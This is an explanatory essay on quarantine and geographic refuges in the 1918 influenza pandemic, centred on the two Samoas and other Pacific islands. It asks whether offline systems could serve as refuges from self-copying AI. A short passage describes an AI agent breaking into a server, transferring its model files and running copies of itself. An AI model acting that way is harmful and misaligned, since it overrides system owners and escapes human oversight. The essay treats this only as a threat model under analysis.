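# Island quarantine and geographic refuges in the 1918 influenza pandemic, and whether offline systems could be refuges from self-copying AI

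## The 1918 pandemic and the ways a community can stay uninfected

In late 1918 influenza killed about a fifth of the people of Western Samoa. American Samoa, the neighbouring island group under US Navy rule, closed its port, guarded its coast and recorded no influenza deaths. It was a refuge, meaning a place or system that stays uninfected, by design, remoteness or luck, while an infection spreads around it.

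### The pandemic

Taubenberger and Morens (2006) estimate in *1918 Influenza* that about 500 million people, a third of the world's population, fell ill. The first wave, in the spring and summer of 1918, made many people ill, but in most places deaths rose little above normal. A far deadlier wave struck both hemispheres at once between September and November, and many countries had a third early in 1919. The virus's origin remains uncertain, though many historians favour the American Midwest.

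Estimates of the dead run from under 20 million to 100 million. A calculation from the 1920s gave 21.5 million, and later researchers kept raising the figure because many deaths had gone unregistered or been attributed to other causes. *Updating the accounts* (2002) gave an estimate of about 50 million, which is still the usual figure, with a real toll possibly twice that. *The 1918 influenza pandemic resulted in less than 20 million global deaths* (2018) gave a much lower total of about 17.5 million. For that paper, researchers at Nivel, a Dutch health research institute, compared deaths from all causes in 1918 and 1919 with deaths in the years on either side, using statistics from 13 countries and British India. They consider anything above 25 million highly unlikely, partly because famine and malaria explain some of India's extra deaths. Their method is more transparent than the older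 ones, but they had to extrapolate to the many places that kept poor records or none.

Death rates from the pandemic varied greatly between places, and this variation matters more to the study of refuges than the total death toll. *Pathogenic Responses among Young Adults during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* (Shanks and Brundage, 2012) gives death rates of 0.5% of the population for Hawaii and 16% for Nauru.

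The pandemic also killed unusually many young adults. Influenza normally kills mostly infants and the old, so a graph of deaths by age is U-shaped. In 1918 the graph had a third peak among young adults, which made it W-shaped. Nearly half of the dead were between 20 and 40, according to Taubenberger and Morens, and *Human determinants of age-dependent patterns of death from infection* identifies no other infection with a W-shaped curve.

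Nobody has settled why the 1918 influenza killed some groups more often than others. The main explanations involve earlier contact with related infections, which may leave a population partly protected. Shanks and Brundage found in the medical records of Australian forces overseas that men who had influenza in the first wave were just as likely as other men to fall ill in the second, but much less likely to die. In *Back to the Future*, Short, Kedzierska and van de Sandt (2018) describe a theory that people born before 1889 had met a similar virus when young and still had antibodies against it, while younger adults had none. Shanks and Brundage instead think that a single earlier infection, with the different strain that circulated after 1889, primed young adults' immune systems to overreact and left their lungs open to bacterial pneumonia. On their account, people who had already had many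 varied infections did better.

Remote peoples had the least prior exposure to influenza. Short and colleagues note that the elderly died at high rates in places such as Alaska and Indigenous Australia, though the pandemic mostly spared them elsewhere. Isolation can therefore keep an infection out for years but make it worse when it arrives.

No one in 1918 knew that a virus caused the pandemic. Scientists mostly blamed a bacterium, *Haemophilus influenzae*, and researchers did not isolate the human influenza virus until 1933. Health officials did understand that influenza spread through the air, so keeping people apart made sense to them. But they had no test for infection and had to judge who was infected by visible symptoms.

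### Ships, inspection and long voyages

Influenza spread as fast as steamships and trains could carry it, and the First World War filled both with soldiers. In *H1N1 and WW1*, Ó Gráda (2024) argues that the war worsened the pandemic by moving infected soldiers and sailors in groups and by limiting how health authorities could respond.

In West Africa, ships carried the disease from port to port. *Spatiotemporal patterns of pandemic influenza-related deaths in allied naval forces during 1918* records that HMS *Mantua* left Portsmouth on 1 August 1918 and infected British warships off Sierra Leone, one of which suffered 7% mortality. *Estimating transportation role in pandemic diffusion in Nigeria* traces the spread down the coast from there. The *Shonga* took the disease from Freetown to Cape Coast and went on to Accra with nearly all her crew sick. The *Bida* then brought infected passengers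 from Accra to Lagos, where influenza had broken out by mid-September. Each landing was an importation, the arrival of an infected carrier who could start local spread.

The usual defence was maritime quarantine, which isolated arriving ships, people and goods for a fixed time before they could land. Australia, for example, imposed seven days' quarantine on any ship that had been in contact with South African or New Zealand ports, as *Public Health in a Federation* describes.

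Whether a port held passengers who looked healthy made a great difference. Strict quarantine holds and monitors everyone who arrives, while partial quarantine immediately releases those who look well. In *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008) counted a quarantine as strict if it lasted at least a day, but the ones they found lasted longer, with five days in American Samoa and seven in Australia. Fiji and Tahiti used partial quarantine, and influenza got into both.

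Inspection fails because people can pass influenza on for a day or two before they feel ill, so a doctor checking arriving passengers for fever will miss those infected the day before. Something like this may have happened in Nome, Alaska. *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* (Khakurel, Sattenspiel and Mamelund, 2025) reconstructs the case from newspapers and death certificates. The last steamship of the season arrived on 20 October 1918, and the town quarantined its passengers. The health officer saw no symptoms, so the town lifted the quarantine on 23 October. Deaths began in early November, and 334 people died, about 8.5% of the population.

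Quarantining arrivals for several days gives a hidden infection time to cause symptoms or run its course. A long voyage has the same effect without a quarantine order. Influenza incubates for about two days, and a patient is infectious for about three, so the virus can survive a month at sea only by repeatedly infecting new people. On a closed ship it may run out of people to infect, or the last people infected may happen not to pass it on.

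Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith (2024) simulated this process in *Transoceanic pathogen transfer in the age of sail and steam*. Their model classes everyone aboard as susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, starts each voyage with one infected person, and estimates the chance that anyone is still infected on arrival. They applied it to real voyages to San Francisco in the early 1850s. A steamship that took three days from Oregon with 74 passengers had a 66% chance of arriving with influenza aboard. For one that took 18 days from Panama with 420 passengers, the chance was 0.1%. Steam weakened this protection by cutting the median passage from Panama from 63 days to 20 and bringing more passengers on each ship.

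These percentages are too comforting for 1918, because they assume that only 5% of the people aboard could catch the disease. Shanks and Brundage judge that nearly everyone was susceptible to the pandemic strain. The difference is easy to work out from the model's own formula. Let R₀ be the average number of people whom one case infects when everybody is susceptible. For a ship carrying N people, the version of the model behind these figures gives

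R₀ (ship) = R₀ (land) × √(N / 100).

The *Boonah*, an Australian troopship, carried 1,095 people on a 17-day passage from South Africa in 1918. If influenza's R₀ is 1.5 on land, it comes to about 5 aboard the ship. If only 5% of those aboard are susceptible, the first case infects 0.25 people on average, transmission usually stops, and Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith calculate a 0.5% chance that the ship brings influenza ashore. If everyone is susceptible, the first case infects five people on average, and 17 days may well be too short for the outbreak to burn out. *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza* also points to faster spread in close quarters during the 1918 pandemic, with a median of 3.82 new infections per case in confined settings such as ships, camps and schools, against 1.80 in ordinary communities. Two weeks on a crowded troopship were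 therefore a poor quarantine, although months under sail had been a fairly good one.

### Why some places escaped

A community that came through 1918 without an outbreak may have shut itself off, or it may have been remote, or simply lucky.

Protective sequestration means shutting a healthy community off before infection reaches it. The term comes from *Nonpharmaceutical Influenza Mitigation Strategies, US Communities, 1918–1920 Pandemic* (Markel, Stern and colleagues, 2006). Residents may not leave, visitors may not enter, and anyone the community does admit usually waits in quarantine first. Gunnison, a mountain town in Colorado, closed itself off this way from the end of October 1918 until late January 1919 and had no cases in town.

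Remoteness protected the Lau and Yasawa islands of Fiji, the only area in the South Pacific where McLeod and colleagues found no report of the pandemic arriving between 1918 and 1922. Fletcher, a Vermont village of 737 people that took no special measures, was probably lucky. It had two cases, but neither started an outbreak. Markel and colleagues attribute this to its location, good fortune or the virus's unexplained tendency to skip some communities.

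These causes are hard to tell apart afterwards, since under any of them the death register shows no influenza deaths. Shanks and Brundage (2012), in *Pacific islands which escaped the 1918–1919 influenza pandemic*, attribute the probable escape of the Solomon Islands and the Gilbert and Ellice Islands to extreme isolation. Officials at the time credited the quarantine that Australia imposed on ships leaving for those islands. Both explanations may be right. Selection is also a problem. Markel and colleagues picked their American communities because they had escaped, so we cannot learn from their list how many others closed just as firmly and caught influenza anyway.

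"Escaped" can also mean either that a community kept the infection out for the whole period of danger or that it only delayed the infection's arrival. Australia delayed influenza, which broke through in January 1919, about three months after it had appeared in New Zealand. American Samoa came much closer to keeping it out, since influenza did not arrive until the 1920s and then killed very few people. Whether a closed community keeps an infection out or only delays it depends on when the danger ends, which the community cannot control. Delay was still worth having in 1918. McLeod and colleagues found lower death rates in the places that influenza reached late, perhaps because the virus had become milder, although they had no good data to confirm this explanation.

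### What a refuge must do

To stay uninfected without relying on luck, a community has to close before the infection arrives, stay closed and supply itself while the danger lasts, and survive reopening.

A community can close itself off in time only if it has warning and decides quickly. Gunnison and the naval station on Yerba Buena Island, in San Francisco Bay, both followed influenza as it spread west in August and September 1918 and acted before they had a case. Cities on the East Coast did not have that time.

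Maintaining a quarantine is harder than starting one, because a successful quarantine looks unnecessary to the people living under it. Douglas, another Alaskan town, kept its restrictions for 41 days and had no deaths. It lifted them in December, then reimposed them after deaths followed. A community also has to tolerate the closure. The commander at Yerba Buena could order sailors to stay on the island, whereas Gunnison needed its residents to cooperate for months.

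Those residents could wait partly because they lived by ranching and could largely feed themselves. A place that depends on imports must either accept deliveries that could bring in the virus or face shortages. New Caledonia got much of its supplies from Australia and went without nearly all shipping for several months. McLeod and colleagues suggest that islands in a future pandemic could keep trading if ships' crews stayed aboard and someone monitored the workers who handled the cargo.

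Isolated communities reopen sooner or later, and the infection may still be circulating outside. New Caledonia missed the 1918 pandemic, and when influenza arrived in 1921 it made most of the local people ill but killed only about 0.1% of residents. Niue, a far more isolated island, also missed the pandemic. An airfield built during the Second World War ended its isolation, and an epidemic in 1944 killed about 4% of the population. Shanks and Brundage suspect that people on very isolated islands had met too few infections to cope well with a new one. They also warn that island records are uneven, and that without laboratory tests some of these epidemics may not have been influenza.

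### The question about AI

Computers can also be isolated, using an air gap, which is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and the outside world. A laptop has an air gap if its owner has removed the wireless hardware, never plugs in a network cable and moves files by memory stick. A worm is software that spreads from one computer to another by copying itself. For example, it might find a vulnerable machine on an office network, install itself there and search for another. Self-copying AI is an AI system that installs and runs working copies of itself on other computers without human help. An AI agent would do this if it broke into a server, transferred its own model files there and started running them.

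Some people reason that because epidemics have always missed some places, self-copying AI would miss some systems too, and that air-gapped and offline systems would be the refuges.

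## The two Samoas in the archives

Germany and the United States divided the Samoan islands in 1899. Germany took the large western islands, Upolu and Savai'i, whose port was Apia. The United States took the smaller eastern ones, mainly for the deep harbour at Pago Pago on Tutuila. New Zealand troops occupied the German part in August 1914 at Britain's request, and their commander, a sheep farmer named Robert Logan, governed it for the rest of the war.

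Much of the evidence about how influenza reached Western Samoa comes from a public inquiry, the Samoan Epidemic Commission (1919). In May 1919 New Zealand's Governor-General appointed three commissioners, who took testimony in New Zealand, Fiji and both Samoas. They travelled to Apia on the *Talune*, the steamer that had brought the disease there. The witnesses were recalling events from half a year earlier, and several had their own conduct to defend. But the commissioners could check one witness against another, and they were willing to blame their own government.

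### The voyage of the *Talune*

The *Talune* carried freight and passengers from Auckland around the islands once a month. In late October 1918 it made a short trip to Lyttelton, in New Zealand's South Island, and what looked like mild influenza spread on board. Back in Auckland, two of the crew were unwell. A doctor diagnosed simple influenza, two other men replaced them, and the ship sailed for the islands on 30 October with a clean bill of health.

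A bill of health described the port a ship had left, not the people on board. Influenza was widespread in Auckland by then, but doctors did not yet have to report it, so nobody wrote it on the certificate. Shipping companies obtained these certificates without consulting the health department, a practice the commissioners thought was open to serious abuse.

The *Talune* reached Suva, in Fiji, on 4 November. The port's health officer examined everyone on board, confirmed that there was influenza and quarantined the ship at the wharf. But local passengers went ashore, and Fijian labourers unloaded the cargo. While the ship was in quarantine, the shipping company also took on about ninety labourers, as it did on every voyage, to work the cargo at each port and return to Suva about twelve days later. Officials at Levuka, the next port, quarantined the ship again, and it left for Apia the same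 evening.

The ship anchored at Apia at 9.35 a.m. on 7 November, which was already 8 November in New Zealand. At least six passengers had influenza, three of them badly, and some of the crew and labourers were ill too. Some passengers doubted that they could land without being quarantined first.

The port health officer, Captain Atkinson, came aboard and held the usual inspection, in which everyone filed past him while their names were ticked off a list. The second officer got out of bed for the inspection and then went back to bed. Atkinson saw that one passenger, a maid, was unwell and told her to go home. He granted the ship pratique, which is permission to have dealings with the shore. He visited the maid later that day, as he had promised, and she died the next day. A clergyman with a high fever called at the bank and on a trader before he went to the hospital.

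The commissioners found that Captain Mawson, the *Talune*'s master, told Atkinson that people on board had colds and seasickness, but did not mention the quarantines at Suva and Levuka. He had not recorded any illness in the ship's log, although the law required it. At Suva he had signed a declaration that the ship was free of infectious disease. He testified that he did so because he did not know influenza was an infectious disease. The chief steward let slip that nobody could go ashore at Suva, but added that things had been all right at Levuka. Atkinson concluded that there must be some disease in Suva itself, but never asked which. He took the clean bill of health from Levuka as reassurance about the ship.

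The historian McLane writes in *A blunder which amounts to a crime* that the captain told the sick to hide their illness so that the ship would not be delayed. The Samoan Epidemic Commission found only that officers, crew and passengers had either kept silent or lacked frankness, and noted that all of them had reasons to avoid quarantine.

Atkinson had never worked as a port health officer before, and his superior, the principal medical officer, had given him no instructions. Neither man knew that Apia had its own port regulations. Officials there were using several sets of rules, which differed on whether influenza was grounds for quarantine. The police still enforced an ordinance that listed influenza as an infectious disease. It dated from the 1890s, when three foreign powers ran the port. A later German regulation had replaced the ordinance and left influenza out. The principal medical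 officer thought that New Zealand's rules applied.

A radio message from New Zealand might have made up for all this. On 6 November, two days before the *Talune* arrived (by New Zealand's calendar), the government there made influenza a notifiable disease, which doctors had to report. Neither the health department nor the defence department told Samoa, though Apia had a wireless station and New Zealand had soldiers stationed there. Atkinson testified that he would have held the ship if he had known. The principal medical officer's diary, quoted in Tyquin's *Problems in paradise*, records that the doctors learned of the serious outbreak in Auckland only from the newspapers that the *Talune* had brought.

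Atkinson could also have taken everyone's temperature. He examined several of the ship's company who complained of illness and found their temperatures normal. He said that checking everyone on every ship would cause delays of days. The commissioners replied that doctors checked everyone on much bigger liners in two to three hours, so an hour would have been enough for the *Talune*. They added that no qualified officer who had seen the results could have let the ship in at once without "criminal carelessness".

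Several passengers were plainly sick when Atkinson inspected the ship at Apia, so the inspection did not fail because infections were hidden. Thermometers would have missed some infected people, but one clear case would have been enough for him to stop the ship.

### Counting the dead

Influenza was epidemic on Upolu within seven days, and then crossed about twenty miles of sea to Savai'i. It reached nearly everyone. At a girls' boarding school on Upolu, 103 of the 104 pupils caught it. Whole households fell ill together, and few people were left to bring food and water or nurse the sick.

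By 31 December 7,542 people had died. The commissioners gave separate counts for the two islands, which add up as follows.

| | Population before the epidemic | Deaths to 31 December 1918 | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10,988 | 3,265 | 29.7% |
| Women | 12,327 | 2,704 | 21.9% |
| Children | 14,863 | 1,573 | 10.6% |
| Everyone | 38,178 | 7,542 | 19.8% |

Men died at nearly three times the rate of children, which fits the pandemic's unusual toll among young adults elsewhere. Death rates were even higher among Samoa's leaders. Shanks, in *Pacific Island Societies Destabilised by Infectious Diseases*, gives rates of 47% for heads of families, 80% for councillors and 47% for the head pastors of the London Missionary Society. He suggests that custom required many people to stay close to a dying chief, and that these crowds exposed chiefs to more of the bacteria that cause pneumonia.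 This is plausible, but nobody recorded who stayed with the chiefs, and part of the difference must be because most leaders were adult men.

The rates also differed by ancestry. Boyd (1968), in *The Military Administration of Western Samoa, 1914-1919*, gives estimates of 20% for Samoans, 33% for people of mixed descent and 2% for Europeans. Prior exposure to influenza may explain some of the difference, and nursing and food probably explain some too.

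Published death rates for Western Samoa range from about 19% to 25%, mostly because they were calculated differently. Dividing 7,542 deaths by 38,178 people gives 19.8%. The commissioners printed 19.62% because they averaged the rates for Upolu and Savai'i without allowing for Upolu's larger population. They also believed that people had kept dying of the after-effects in 1919, and that the true total might be 8,500, which is 22% of the population. NZHistory's *Influenza in Samoa*, a New Zealand government history, uses this figure.

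Writers soon began to mix the two counts. The newspaper report *Influenza Death-Roll* gave 8,500 deaths and a population loss of 19.62%, but the percentage corresponds to the smaller count. A century later, *A 100 years ago today a death ship from NZ arrived* (Wilson, Baker and colleagues, 2018) attributed a figure of 22% to the Commission, which had published the count of 8,500 but not that percentage.

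The figure of a quarter may come from dividing by the wrong population. The British Ministry of Health's *Report on the Pandemic of Influenza, 1918-19* (1920) gave 7,542 deaths out of a population of 30,738, which was the estimated number of people still alive at the end of 1918. Dividing by that number gives 24.5%. McLane puts the loss at "at least 24 percent". *Leading a nation to catastrophe* reports that the historian Judy Bennett suggested 23% to Houlahan. Another historian, Damon Salesa, gave a range of 22 to 25% to RNZ, New Zealand's public radio, in 2018.

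Village officials had to count the dead during the disaster, so more exact arithmetic would not settle the death rate. "About a fifth" is the safest summary, and 22% is likely if the later deaths are included.

### How American Samoa closed

Governor John Poyer, a naval officer, ruled American Samoa's population of about 8,000 almost without supervision. Foreign ships could land only at Pago Pago, where naval doctors had been boarding arrivals since 1902. The quarantine station, on an islet in the harbour, held only ten people, so the crews of quarantined ships stayed on board while guards in boats kept them away from the shore.

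Accounts differ on who first closed the port. McLane (2013), in *Paradise Locked*, writes that Poyer read about the pandemic in newspapers and radio briefings, and at the end of October ordered a quarantine on all outside traffic on his own initiative. McLane's source is Alfred Crosby's 1976 history. The Samoan Epidemic Commission, which visited Pago Pago in 1919 after Poyer had left, reported that the quarantine began with the steamer *Sonoma*, which called on 3 November on its way from San Francisco to Sydney. By its account, the health officer found two passengers with pneumonia after influenza and decided to quarantine the ship. The sources agree that Washington had sent no warning.

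Both versions could be true if Poyer gave a general order and the health officer applied it. But McLane also writes that a "limited" quarantine was in place against Western Samoa by 14 November, which is puzzling if Poyer had closed the territory to everyone two weeks before. The difference matters because boats often crossed between the two Samoas. If Poyer acted in October, his quarantine was already in force when the *Talune* reached Apia. If the health officer was only reacting to one ship, boats from Upolu may have landed under ordinary rules during the first week of the epidemic, and American Samoa was luckier than its reputation suggests.

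The treatment of the *Sonoma* is clearer. Fourteen people aboard had caught influenza since the ship left San Francisco, and one had died. Doctors isolated the two pneumonia patients in the naval dispensary and held the passengers bound for Western Samoa for five days, fumigating their belongings and checking their temperatures. Everyone else stayed on the ship. Nobody ashore caught influenza. The Americans had detained travellers who might have carried influenza to Apia, four days before the *Talune* brought it there.

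As news came from the west, Poyer tightened the rules. By 14 November, anyone leaving for Western Samoa had to accept that they might not be allowed back for some time. On 20 November he announced by radio that every vessel from Apia would have to spend five days in absolute quarantine before handling any mail or cargo. According to McLane, a complete ban on travel from Western Samoa began on 23 November.

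Logan soon tested the rule, perhaps unintentionally, by sending his own vessel with a parcel of mail for a San Francisco-bound mail steamer in Pago Pago. Poyer went out to meet the vessel and, from two boat-lengths away, told its master that the crew and mail could land after five days. The master asked whether he could pass the mail straight to the steamer without anyone going ashore. Poyer refused because he was responsible for the steamer while it was in his harbour, and the vessel took the mail back to Apia.

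On 7 December Poyer asked Logan to stop vessels from leaving for Pago Pago until ten days after the last patient in Western Samoa had recovered. He also extended the full quarantine to the other islands under Britain's Western Pacific High Commission.

Closing the port still left the rest of the coast open to boats. Samoans had sailed between the islands for centuries, and an American patrol could not have watched every beach. Shanks and Brundage note that people from Western Samoa did set out in ocean-going canoes to find shelter in the east. The three district chiefs, Mauga, Satele and Tufele, organised Samoan patrols around the islands, which prevented landings and sent every boat to Pago Pago for quarantine. McLane argues that the whole effort depended on these chiefs, because one missed landing on a secluded beach would have undone it. This slightly overstates the danger of a single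 landing, since one case does not always start an outbreak, but the territory could not have relied on such luck for months.

The rules were stricter for Samoans than for whites. By January 1919 ships from Apia could not bring any Samoan or part-Samoan crew, and Samoan passengers had to wait nine days while other passengers waited five. Among healthy arrivals on uninfected ships, white residents of Pago Pago could isolate at home, but Samoans had to isolate in the hospital. When Samoans complained, Poyer's successor, Warren Terhune, replied that they would otherwise scatter across the island, where the health officer could not check them, and reminded them that "our methods have saved your lives". McLane traces the rules to official fears that Samoans were both more vulnerable and less willing to comply. Those fears might justify closer supervision, but they don't justify the four extra days,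 because neither vulnerability nor unwillingness to comply makes an infection last longer.

In mid-1920 every ship still faced a five-day quarantine, even if everyone on board was healthy, and had to bring a list of the temperatures taken when it left San Francisco or Sydney. Officials relaxed the restrictions in 1921 and turned the quarantine station into staff housing. That year 85 ships called, more than in any pre-war year for which McLane gives a count.

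### The radio link and the offer of help

Poyer's radio message of 20 November to the American consul in Apia became the most disputed document of the epidemic. Poyer sent his sympathy to the consul's wife, who was ill, reported no cases, explained the five-day quarantine and finished by asking whether "we can be of any service or assistance".

Logan saw the message and did not reply. He told the commissioners that he took the last line as an offer to help the consul's wife. *Samoan Epidemic Commission* (1919), a report of his testimony in the Thames Star newspaper, adds that he read the message only as a censor and would have expected an official offer to come to him directly. The commissioners accepted that the wording was ambiguous and that he might easily have misread it.

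They still blamed him for not asking. Pago Pago was ten hours away by steamer and had at least three naval doctors and many trained orderlies. Logan's administration knew it needed doctors. According to Tyquin, it had telegraphed Wellington for help on 19 November, the day before Poyer's message, but Wellington had refused because New Zealand needed all its doctors. Australia sent a relief ship instead, which landed six surgeons and 18 medical orderlies on 3 December, nearly four weeks after the *Talune* arrived.

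On 28 November, after the Americans had turned his mail away, Logan ordered the Apia wireless station to stop communicating with Pago Pago. He did not tell the Americans. He explained that his only fit operator needed rest and that the link took up an hour and a half a day. The operator testified that it took about twenty minutes, that he was working only six hours a day and that he had never complained. The commissioners concluded that Logan either did not know how the station was working or had cut the link "in a moment of exasperation".

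McLane describes a broader offer. He writes that at about the time of Poyer's request of 7 December, all the doctors, nurses and corpsmen in American Samoa volunteered to go to Western Samoa, and Logan's administration never answered. By then the radio link was closed and the Australians had arrived, so the offer would have had to be sent another way and would have done less good. Perhaps there were two offers. If there was only one, its date matters a great deal, because an offer on 20 November could have brought three more doctors and nearly thirty trained assistants to feed and nurse people at the height of the epidemic.

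The testimony supports the charge that Logan overlooked an unclear offer of American help when he should have been asking for help himself, and then cut off contact with the neighbours who could have given it. This is a narrower charge than the one in many later accounts, which say simply that he refused American help.

### How far the comparison holds

The two Samoas make an unusually good comparison because they were so alike. Their people shared a language, churches and customs, and often married across the boundary. McLane finds no difference in diet, climate or ancestry that could have protected the easterners. Influenza had reached the islands repeatedly since the 1830s, so neither population was new to it.

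The two Samoas had very different economies and governments. Apia was a commercial port. Europeans owned about a fifth of the land in Western Samoa, and their plantations depended on imported labour and regular shipping. About three times as many foreign ships visited Apia as Pago Pago, which received 65 vessels from overseas in 1913, so influenza had fewer chances to reach American Samoa. The Navy had also banned the sale of land to outsiders there and sold the islanders' main export, dried coconut, at an annual auction, so there were few traders to object to a quarantine.

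McLane gives most weight to two political differences. Poyer could act without waiting for Washington, while Logan had little guidance and waited for orders. The Americans had also left the chiefs' authority largely alone, while German governors had weakened it in the west, so Logan had no comparable allies to organise a coastal patrol.

This explains well why American Samoa could keep its quarantine going, but it is less convincing about what happened on 7 November. McLane writes that Logan would have faced hostile traders and could not easily have enforced a quarantine. But the *Talune* got in because an inexperienced doctor passed it without knowing what was on board, not because Logan weighed these problems and gave way. Western Samoa could quarantine ships when it knew of a danger, and had closed Apia to passengers and cargo because of smallpox in 1913. Boyd also shows that Logan learned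 to uphold the chiefs' authority and left village affairs mostly to them.

Part of the difference was luck in the shipping routes. Pago Pago's regular steamers came from San Francisco and Australia, and the mail from California brought newspapers full of news about the pandemic. Apia depended more on Auckland, where the outbreak was only a few weeks old. The *Talune* went on from Apia to Tonga and never called at Pago Pago. The Americans handled their own infected ship properly, but nobody can say how they would have dealt with a captain who hid two earlier quarantines.

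The record before 1918 is a better test of McLane's explanation, because the Navy, the chiefs and the single port were already in place. That record is mixed. Strict quarantine stopped measles on a ship in 1908, but influenza entered in 1901 and 1913. Both influenza outbreaks were mild, and nobody could identify the ship responsible for the one in 1913.

The worst failure was with measles in 1911. In late 1910, a vessel called the *Dawn* carried a case from Tonga to Apia. Officials quarantined the vessel there, but it left early and sailed to Pago Pago, where the Americans quarantined it again. Meanwhile, the monthly freight ship from Auckland had brought measles back to Apia. When the *Dawn* started carrying passengers between the two Samoas again, the infection soon spread to Pago Pago. The Navy reimposed a rigid quarantine too late to stop the outbreak, which killed 24 of every 1,000 people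 on Tutuila and 27 of every 1,000 in the outlying Manu'a islands.

Western Samoa may have done slightly better than American Samoa in 1911. *Guardians and Wards*, a study of Samoan resistance to New Zealand's rule, records 657 deaths there from measles and dysentery that year, about 19 per 1,000. Counts from the period are rough, but nothing in them suggests that naval government and strong chiefs protected American Samoa in 1911.

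In 1911 the Americans had let passenger traffic resume while Apia was still a danger. In 1918 they banned travel from Western Samoa at the height of the epidemic, and when they admitted passengers from Apia again, they held them for at least five days. Influenza was also easier to quarantine than measles. Measles usually takes about 14 days to appear, so a short quarantine can release people who are still incubating it, while most influenza infections appear within five days. American Samoa's institutions made a long quarantine possible, but its success also depended on officials judging correctly when to reopen and on the infection usually appearing within the five-day hold.

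American Samoa had 8,058 people at the 1920 census. If 19.8% of them had died, the toll would have been about 1,590. At 22.3%, the rate corresponding to 8,500 deaths in the west, it would have been about 1,790. By this rough calculation, the quarantine prevented about 1,600 to 1,800 deaths.

This assumes that influenza would have reached American Samoa without the quarantine, which is very likely given the *Sonoma* and the canoes. It also assumes that influenza would have killed as large a share of people there as in Western Samoa, which is less certain. Many people in Western Samoa died because nobody could feed or nurse them, and American Samoa had three doctors and almost thirty assistants for a much smaller population. The *Talune* carried the same infection to Tonga, where McLane (2013), in *Setting a Barricade against the East Wind*, estimates that 4 to 8% of people died. At those rates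 American Samoa would have lost about 320 to 640 people.

It is harder to say whether Western Samoa would have escaped if Atkinson had held the *Talune*. A quarantine like Suva's, with labourers still handling the cargo, might well have failed. Even five days of strict isolation might have been too short, because the infection was still spreading on board. Two days after the ship left Apia, 70 of its 85 Fijian labourers were ill. Officials would have had to wait until the last patient recovered, and then do the same with every infected ship for months, at a port with three times Pago Pago's traffic. The commissioners had reason to doubt that anyone would be so careful. At Suva in May 1919, they saw three passengers bound for Samoa leave the quarantine island and board the *Talune* before their isolation was over. Still, even a few weeks' delay would have given Apia time to learn what was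 coming, store food and ask for doctors.

### Political consequences

The contrast with American Samoa made the deaths a political grievance. Colonel Robert Tate replaced Logan in January 1919, and eight days after he arrived, Samoan leaders gave him a petition asking New Zealand to hand the territory to the United States. If that was impossible, they wanted Britain's Colonial Office to govern them directly. Boyd thinks the epidemic prompted the petition but that other factors contributed, including a pro-American trader's agitation and the better terms American Samoans got for their coconut crop. People on Savai'i had not heard of the petition, and one district of Upolu opposed it. Its sponsors withdrew it in February.

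Samoans in the east drew the same comparison. In 1919 a ship's crew was singing a Samoan version of "The Star-Spangled Banner" that said many had died on Upolu and no one on Tutuila, and that blessed the American governor. Logan never seems to have understood how people felt. In August 1919 he wrote that the Samoans' resentment was temporary and that, like children, they would get over it.

Educated Samoans circulated the Commission's findings, and Tate told his government that the epidemic had left people deeply angry. In the 1920s this anger contributed to the Mau, a mostly peaceful movement against New Zealand's rule. *Guardians and Wards* treats the epidemic as one of several causes of the movement, and places it at the end of a century in which foreigners had repeatedly brought disease. When the Mau petitioned King George V in 1929, influenza was its first complaint. That December, New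 Zealand police fired on a Mau march in Apia and killed at least nine people, including the high chief Tupua Tamasese Lealofi. Western Samoa became independent in 1962, and American Samoa is still a United States territory.

New Zealand apologised in 2002. In her *Address to state luncheon, Samoa* (Clark, 2002), Prime Minister Helen Clark expressed regret for the shootings, the banishment of Samoan leaders and "the decision taken by the New Zealand authorities" to let the *Talune* dock. The Commission's evidence describes a less deliberate process, in which several officials each failed to ask a question or pass on a warning.

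RNZ's *Mixed reaction in Samoa to NZ government apology* (2002) reported differing Samoan responses to the apology. Prime Minister Tuilaepa Sailele implied that it was unnecessary because the two countries had settled the matter in their Treaty of Friendship. Another minister thought it was too little. Tupua Tamasese Efi, a former prime minister whose uncle had died in the 1929 shooting, welcomed it and said he had struggled not to cry.

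## Comparisons across Pacific islands

The two Samoas are a single comparison, and luck in the shipping routes explains part of the difference between them. If strict quarantine kept influenza out, other Pacific islands that used it should also have escaped, or at least caught influenza later than islands without it.

### Eleven places

McLeod and colleagues looked for evidence about border control across the South Pacific in four databases of published research, the national archives of New Zealand and Australia, and material from government departments and regional health organisations. They identified 25 jurisdictions, which they defined as countries, territories or states that could run their own border controls. They found nothing about border control for 14 of these, so their comparison covers the other 11.

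The table gives their classifications and death rates. The arrival dates come partly from their paper and partly from other accounts of the same epidemics.

| Place | Border control | Influenza arrived | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict, 5 days | 1920 or 1926 | 0 |
| New Caledonia | Strict, 7 days, at Australian ports | July 1921 | Under 10 |
| Tasmania | Strict, 7 days | August 1919 | 0.81 |
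| Mainland Australia | Strict, 7 days | January 1919 | 2.4 |
| Fiji | Partial | November 1918 | 52 |
| Tahiti | Partial | 1918 | 190 |
| New Zealand | None | October 1918 | 7.4 |
| Guam | None | October 1918 | 45 |
| Western Samoa | None | November 1918 | 220 |
| Tonga | None | November 1918 | 840 (an error) |
| Nauru | None | 1918 or 1920 | 160 |

McLeod and colleagues' rate for Tonga cannot be right. It would mean that more than four in five Tongans died, yet they call Western Samoa's death rate the worst on record for the pandemic. They may have meant 84 per 1,000, which is just above McLane's estimate of 4 to 8% (40 to 80 per 1,000).

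Influenza reached all four places with strict quarantine later than it reached Fiji, Tahiti, Tonga and Western Samoa. If quarantine made no difference and the four latest arrivals fell at random among the eleven places, there would be a one in 330 chance that they were the four places with strict quarantine.

That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it counts the four places as separate trials. Tasmania is part of Australia, and New Caledonia relied on a quarantine that Australia ran, so the comparison is closer to a test of two systems, one American and one Australian. The sample may also favour quarantine, because McLeod and colleagues could use only places with written accounts, and officials had a good reason to write about a quarantine that seemed to work. Local health officials credited quarantine in all four strict cases.

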